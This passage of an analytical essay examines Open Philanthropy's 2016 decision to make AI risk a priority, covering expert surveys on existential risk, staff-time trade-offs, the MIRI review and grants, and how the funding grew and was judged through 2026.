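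Etzioni also thought that AI was nowhere near dangerous. His institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass a science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Inverse reported that thousands of teams competed but none scored above 60%, even though the challenge used only the multiple-choice questions.

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent its fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf, asking when we would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of those who answered chose within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in September, too late for Karnofsky's post, in an article arguing that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

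Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had treated any answer of more than 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted Russell, who had given that answer, among the unworried. They wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also answered the point about autonomy by repeating that a system with a badly chosen objective can be dangerous without being conscious or malevolent.

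In November Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said he and his critics still differed on many details. Dafoe and Russell were right about what his survey measured, but it was still useful evidence about timing and gave some support to those who thought most of the work could wait.

Dafoe and Russell preferred an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which did ask about harm. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But enthusiasts were more likely to take part. About 64% of the people invited from a conference on artificial general intelligence completed the survey, compared with 31% overall, and the conference group tended to expect human-level AI sooner.

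Etzioni later said that developments such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems would make him worry that general AI was close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post that reports his list, replies that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before anyone could use such cars and doctors in practice. Open Philanthropy could usefully have asked the sceptics it met in 2016 for similar lists, because a funder can check specific predictions over time.

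### What larger surveys found

Both sides had also cited lists of eminent supporters. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to Marginal Revolution's collection of sceptics with a list of prominent researchers who were worried. Neither list could show how common either opinion was, because that required asking everyone in a defined group of researchers.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues consulted people who might disagree by inviting everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 to take a survey. The survey opened on 3 May 2016, three days before Karnofsky's post. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated it in October 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals.

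| | Who was asked | Who answered | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, early 2016 | Researchers his team chose | 25 of 35 (71%) | not reported | not reported |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | AAAI fellows | 80 of 193 (41%) | not asked | not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 5% | 48% |
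| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 5% | 70% |

The "extremely bad" outcomes in the table are those such as human extinction, and their probabilities assume that machines can eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 median of 5% supports Karnofsky's claim that the danger deserved attention. Only 12% of respondents wanted society to give safety research less priority.

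The same survey gave much less support to his claim that people should work on the problem now. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument about badly specified goals, and 70% agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it was less valuable at that time than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Slate Star Codex concluded that researchers found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet.

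These answers are consistent with wanting more safety research, since a researcher might want a tiny field to double in size and still consider it less valuable than the rest of AI. Even so, Open Philanthropy had described the people it spoke to as generally supportive, and it would have learned more by asking each of them this question. The answers concerned tractability, which Karnofsky considered the weakest part of his case.

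Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the 2016 survey, and several of its authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or AI Impacts, so it was not independent of the network. Its design gave some protection against bias, because the invitation did not mention the subject and the authors compared respondents with non-respondents. Respondents averaged 2,740 citations, compared with 4,528 for non-respondents, and had about two and a half years less experience. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, but the differences do suggest that eminent researchers were somewhat harder to reach, as Karnofsky had also found.

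By 2023 more researchers took the problem seriously. About 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field, but they still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet about 55% thought public concern about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

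Such probabilities are sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between versions of the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The survey's 5% figure is therefore less reliable than its broader finding that many researchers do not dismiss the danger.

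Critics have also objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had talked to Open Philanthropy's staff in 2014, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Sceptics can therefore drop out even when a survey has a defined sample. Grace and colleagues checked whether non-response had distorted the results and found no sign that it had changed them much, but such checks cannot fully measure the opinions of people who never answered.

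Samples that people choose to join can be far less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a talk at Harvard a similar question. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but the choice to attend probably explains much of the gap.

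Newer evidence on researchers' opinions is limited. In October 2025, AI Impacts said in its *FAQ* that results from a 2024 round of the survey were "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. The largest recent expert exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method that Karnofsky had hoped for and involved 272 people. But it recruited people with experience of identifying or dealing with harm from AI, so it cannot show what the wider field believes. Among people whose invitations the organisers could track, 20% completed it.

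*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, much as Karnofsky had found in 2016. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. The arguments may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about the subject. A funder could test these explanations by paying randomly chosen researchers to spend a week studying the best arguments from both sides, and recording their estimates before and after.

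## Committing staff time and money

In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI a top priority mainly by giving it the time of senior staff. Karnofsky called AI the organisation's largest bet that year, measured in staff time, which he considered scarcer than money. He did not expect to find many large grants to make at first, and by the end of the year AI had received less money than any of the other three main causes.

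### Why a funder short of staff chose a slow cause

Dewey was to work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each spend a significant part of their time on it. Karnofsky expected this to have "major opportunity costs", because he and Beckstead also helped choose new causes, refine cost-effectiveness estimates and improve how Open Philanthropy published its reasoning. Open Philanthropy set no target for its scientific research grants in 2016, partly because AI would take senior staff time. Hiring couldn't quickly relieve this shortage, since the team had roughly doubled in 2015 and its managers had little capacity to train anyone else.

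A funder in this position would normally look for shovel-ready grants, and Karnofsky said that this was his own default. The trade-off is easier to see as a formula:

> good done per hour of staff time = dollars granted per hour × good done per dollar

Suppose an hour of work leads to $20,000 in grants in a familiar cause but only $5,000 in AI. The hour is then better used on AI only if each dollar granted there does more than four times as much good. Karnofsky thought the cause was strong enough to outweigh its demands on staff. He also expected the first year's work to make later grants easier to find, which this calculation leaves out. If staff learn enough in the first year to grant $20,000 an hour from then on, the slow start matters little.

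Karnofsky expected more philanthropists to adopt similar methods over time, so Open Philanthropy's own grants would make less difference later. This was a reason to act early in all its best causes, including AI.

Some of the expected setbacks to other work did occur. Open Philanthropy had still not chosen its focus areas in science by the end of the year, and it did not publish a planned summary of lessons from the history of philanthropy. AI was only part of the reason, because separating from GiveWell also took more time than expected. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that the AI work had not required cutting or suspending any other top-priority work. His statement is consistent with his earlier warning if the delayed work was less important.

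### The working principles and what they cost

Karnofsky set out principles for the work in May 2016. Staff were to keep AI's benefits in view, involve technical experts closely, and seek a lot of advice before making major grants. He preferred projects that could help in many different futures, because nobody could predict when transformative AI would arrive or what form it would take. He also wanted to concentrate on the risks with the highest stakes.

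Open Philanthropy's wide consultation with machine learning researchers led directly to at least one grant. During it, Open Philanthropy met Yoshua Bengio and several of his students, and it later gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that Bengio could change his projects as the field developed. Some technical advisers had reservations about his research plan, but Open Philanthropy also valued the chance to interest his students, because many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory.

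Involving experts took a lot of work, as the review of MIRI shows. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, which four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

The advisers were not impressed by MIRI's five results, which Open Philanthropy described as about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers,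 was the most optimistic about the work.

Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years. It wanted to support unusual approaches, recognise MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem, and compensate MIRI's staff for their time on the review. MIRI (2016) described the money as funding for the coming year and its largest grant so far.

The grant came to $5,000 for each hour Dewey spent on the research programme, counting no one else's time. But the review also kept $2.5 million from going to research the advisers doubted. A year later Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. MIRI later turned away from technical research, which makes the first review's caution look wiser than the larger renewal.

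### The grants of 2016

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $100 million in grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million in 2015. About $11 million was for AI, compared with about $21 million for biosecurity, $20 million for criminal justice reform and $15 million for farm animal welfare. The biosecurity programme officer started only mid-year but recommended almost twice as much as the AI team, beginning with ready-to-fund grants to organisations that staff already knew. A single grant to the Center for Health Security made up $16 million of the biosecurity total.

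Four grants made up nearly all of the AI total:

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Average per year | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56m | 5 years | $1.11m | Technical research |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4m | 4 years | $0.6m | Technical research |
| Future of Humanity Institute | $2.0m | not fixed | not applicable | Reserves and new staff |
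| MIRI | $0.5m | 1 year | $0.5m | Technical research |

The $11 million was promised over several years, so it isn't directly comparable to the $6.56 million that Farquhar estimated the whole field spent in 2016. The three grants with fixed periods came to about $2.2 million a year, or a third of Farquhar's total. Even that overstates their effect on 2016, because Open Philanthropy counted a grant once its leaders had approved it, even if the paperwork took months. It did not award the Montreal grant until July 2017.

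The grant to the Future of Humanity Institute is harder to spread over time because the institute planned to put £1 million of the £1.62 million into reserves, raising them to slightly more than a year's spending. Reserves can be useful even if unspent. Open Philanthropy noted that larger reserves would let the institute offer someone a job before knowing whether its next academic grant would come through.

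Long commitments can also make new institutions possible. Stuart Russell, who led the Berkeley centre, did not plan to announce it without substantial new funding. He estimated the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually $7 million a year. He had also applied for a large government grant, but Open Philanthropy did not wait for the result because competition was strong and the decision was months away. Its grant covered half to three-quarters of the first-year budget, and it expected the five-year commitment to help Russell recruit.

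### How well the grants matched the risks

Karnofsky had named misuse and accidents as the two risks with the highest stakes. About four-fifths of the money in the four main grants funded technical research, which mostly concerned accidents. Technical research already received about three times as much as strategy, by Farquhar's count. The first year's grants therefore did little to correct the shortage of work on misuse and rivalry between states.

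The Future of Humanity Institute was the main recipient for strategy work, and its grant also covered a biosecurity researcher. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI. But it wrote that the institute had limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy, and Karnofsky had wanted institutions with strong policy expertise. Open Philanthropy also worried that the institute's junior researchers received little guidance, yet the institute planned to spend everything outside the reserves on more junior staff. Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had worked at the institute. It may still have been the best choice, but an investigator without that connection could have tested the case more independently.

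The other strategy grants were very small. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* (2017) records $32,000 for that project, about 0.3% of the year's AI total. The amounts grew once Open Philanthropy found organisations it wanted to support. It later recommended up to £13.4 million over three years for the Future of Humanity Institute's work on AI, biosecurity and other long-term questions, and in 2019 it paid $55 million to establish the policy centre at Georgetown. The 2016 imbalance therefore seems to have resulted more from which organisations were ready to receive money than from a settled view that misuse mattered less.

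### The one-year review

Karnofsky had promised to formally review progress after about a year and reconsider how senior staff spent their time. In his annual post on 2016, he briefly reported that Open Philanthropy felt much better informed and still considered the cause highly promising, but could not yet point to any tangible impact. It planned to keep Dewey working on the cause full-time and several others for part of their time.

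Dewey reassessed the case more fully in his 2017 talk. The field still looked very neglected, because few other funders had entered it despite growing interest in AI. He placed tractability towards the upper end of the range Open Philanthropy had expected. He also kept the original forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI fixed to 2036, so that "within 20 years" would not move forward every year.

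Dewey was judging a programme he ran, so an outside opinion would have been valuable. Open Philanthropy also completed an internal review of its AI grants in 2017, and Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it might publish a summary later. A larger problem was that Karnofsky had not said in his May 2016 post what result would make Open Philanthropy reduce its commitment. If he had said, for example, that Beckstead would return to other work unless the team found $10 million in good grants, readers could have checked whether Open Philanthropy followed that rule.

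Dewey still measured progress mainly by the growth and quality of the research fields, but some grants had more specific tests. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that after two years the Berkeley centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It expected not to renew the Montreal grant if Bengio spent at least half of the money on research that Open Philanthropy did not find promising.

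Both institutions later received more money. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* gives the centre's January 2021 renewal as $11.96 million over five years, about twice the original annual amount. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2 million over two years for the Montreal institute. The renewals suggest Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but they do not show how good its forecasts were. A 50% forecast is consistent with either outcome, so a funder can test its judgement only by checking many forecasts together.

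Other causes produced much more visible results. At a public event in December 2017 (transcript in GiveWell 2018), Karnofsky said that the farm animal groups Open Philanthropy funded had won hundreds of promises from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. If the companies keep those promises, about 300 million hens at a time could benefit. He said he had seen fewer results from the work on global catastrophic risks, and attributed the difference to that work's longer time horizon. This is a fair explanation, but a failing AI programme could also have shown few results after one year.

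### How the commitment grew

Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million for AI in 2017. A three-year grant to OpenAI accounted for $30 million, and another $6.5 million went to technical safety research at MIRI, Berkeley and Stanford. Excluding the OpenAI grant, the total was about the same as in 2016.

AI's share of Open Philanthropy's giving remained modest for years. Longterm Wiki (2026) cites an outside estimate that the organization spent about $336 million on AI safety between 2017 and 2024, or 12% of its total. That figure probably uses a narrow definition, because Coefficient Giving counts half that amount in 2024 alone for technical safety, security and field building. In 2025, roughly nine years after AI became a top priority for senior staff, this work received about a third of everything Open Philanthropy directed.

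The increase in AI grants in 2026 surprised even the leaders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In March, Berger wrote in its annual letter that AI grants might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use much more money later. Within months, it was on course to commit more than $1 billion, roughly 90 times the 2016 figure.

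### Successes and regrets

In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger wrote that Karnofsky's 2016 view of AI and the investments in field building seemed "very prescient in hindsight". In his 2026 letter, he admitted that he had at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, and that people who expected rapid progress had made better predictions than he had.

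His favourite example of an early bet is the MATS training programme. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 people. Coefficient Giving also cites the more than 4,500 people who have taken online AI safety courses from the non-profit BlueDot Impact, and the tests of dangerous capabilities that governments now use.

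These are real achievements, but they are the examples a funder would choose to publicise. Hits-based giving should produce many failures, and a reader needs to know how many to judge the grants as a whole. Berger disclosed that his wife joined MATS in December 2025, which is another reason to want an independent assessment of that programme. The number of course graduates measures activity, and some of them would have entered the field anyway.

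Berger thought Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety research. It had trouble hiring qualified senior people. Earlier research had also produced disappointing results, and the organization was slow to notice that better AI systems were making such work more productive. Its spending in this area more than tripled in 2025, after it built a larger team and invited proposals on specific subjects.

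Open Philanthropy had also recognised early that someone might steal the files that make up a powerful AI model, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for grants to prevent such theft. Both failures came partly from a shortage of senior staff time, which Karnofsky had committed heavily in 2016. A funder can't sustain that commitment for a decade unless it replaces people who leave or change jobs. Karnofsky left in April 2024, and three of the longest-serving staff working on AI strategy left in 2025, although others, including Muehlhauser and Zabel, stayed.

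Berger was also surprised by how strongly opponents of AI safety rules organised in 2024. He wondered whether safety advocates had gone too far, and noted that the original version of a proposed California law seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful critics. Open Philanthropy later renamed its AI programme because some people had wrongly concluded that it opposed AI development in general. Karnofsky had made it a principle to keep AI's benefits in mind, but the public had evidently paid more attention to the warnings.

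### Too slow or too fast

Critics disagree about the pace partly because they are judging different activities. Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy had moved too readily into supporting an AI developer, and Washington critics objected to how quickly it gained influence over policy through its funding. Habryka complained that concern for public relations had stifled it, which suggests that it was too cautious. Berger's regret was about technical research. They could all be right. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI more than four times as much as it gave through the three main technical safety grants combined, and the field might have gained more if the money had been divided differently.

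By 2026 Open Philanthropy had decided that its procedures were too slow. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Open Philanthropy recently approved $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with the founder. That was 20 times the size of the MIRI grant, which had required months of expert reviews. Staff time was still the main limit on its work, so shorter investigations let each grantmaker do more.

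The new speed makes sense if transformative AI may be only a few years away, since a year's delay would use up much of the time in which a grant could help. It also weakens the 2016 principle of seeking advice and thinking carefully before every major grant. In his letter, Berger favoured shorter checks for low-risk grants, while Open Philanthropy later said it had removed delays especially for grants that were clearly good enough to fund. Those standards can conflict, as they did for the 2017 OpenAI grant, which looked very promising to the people who approved it but risked speeding up AI development. A similar proposal today should still get a slow review.
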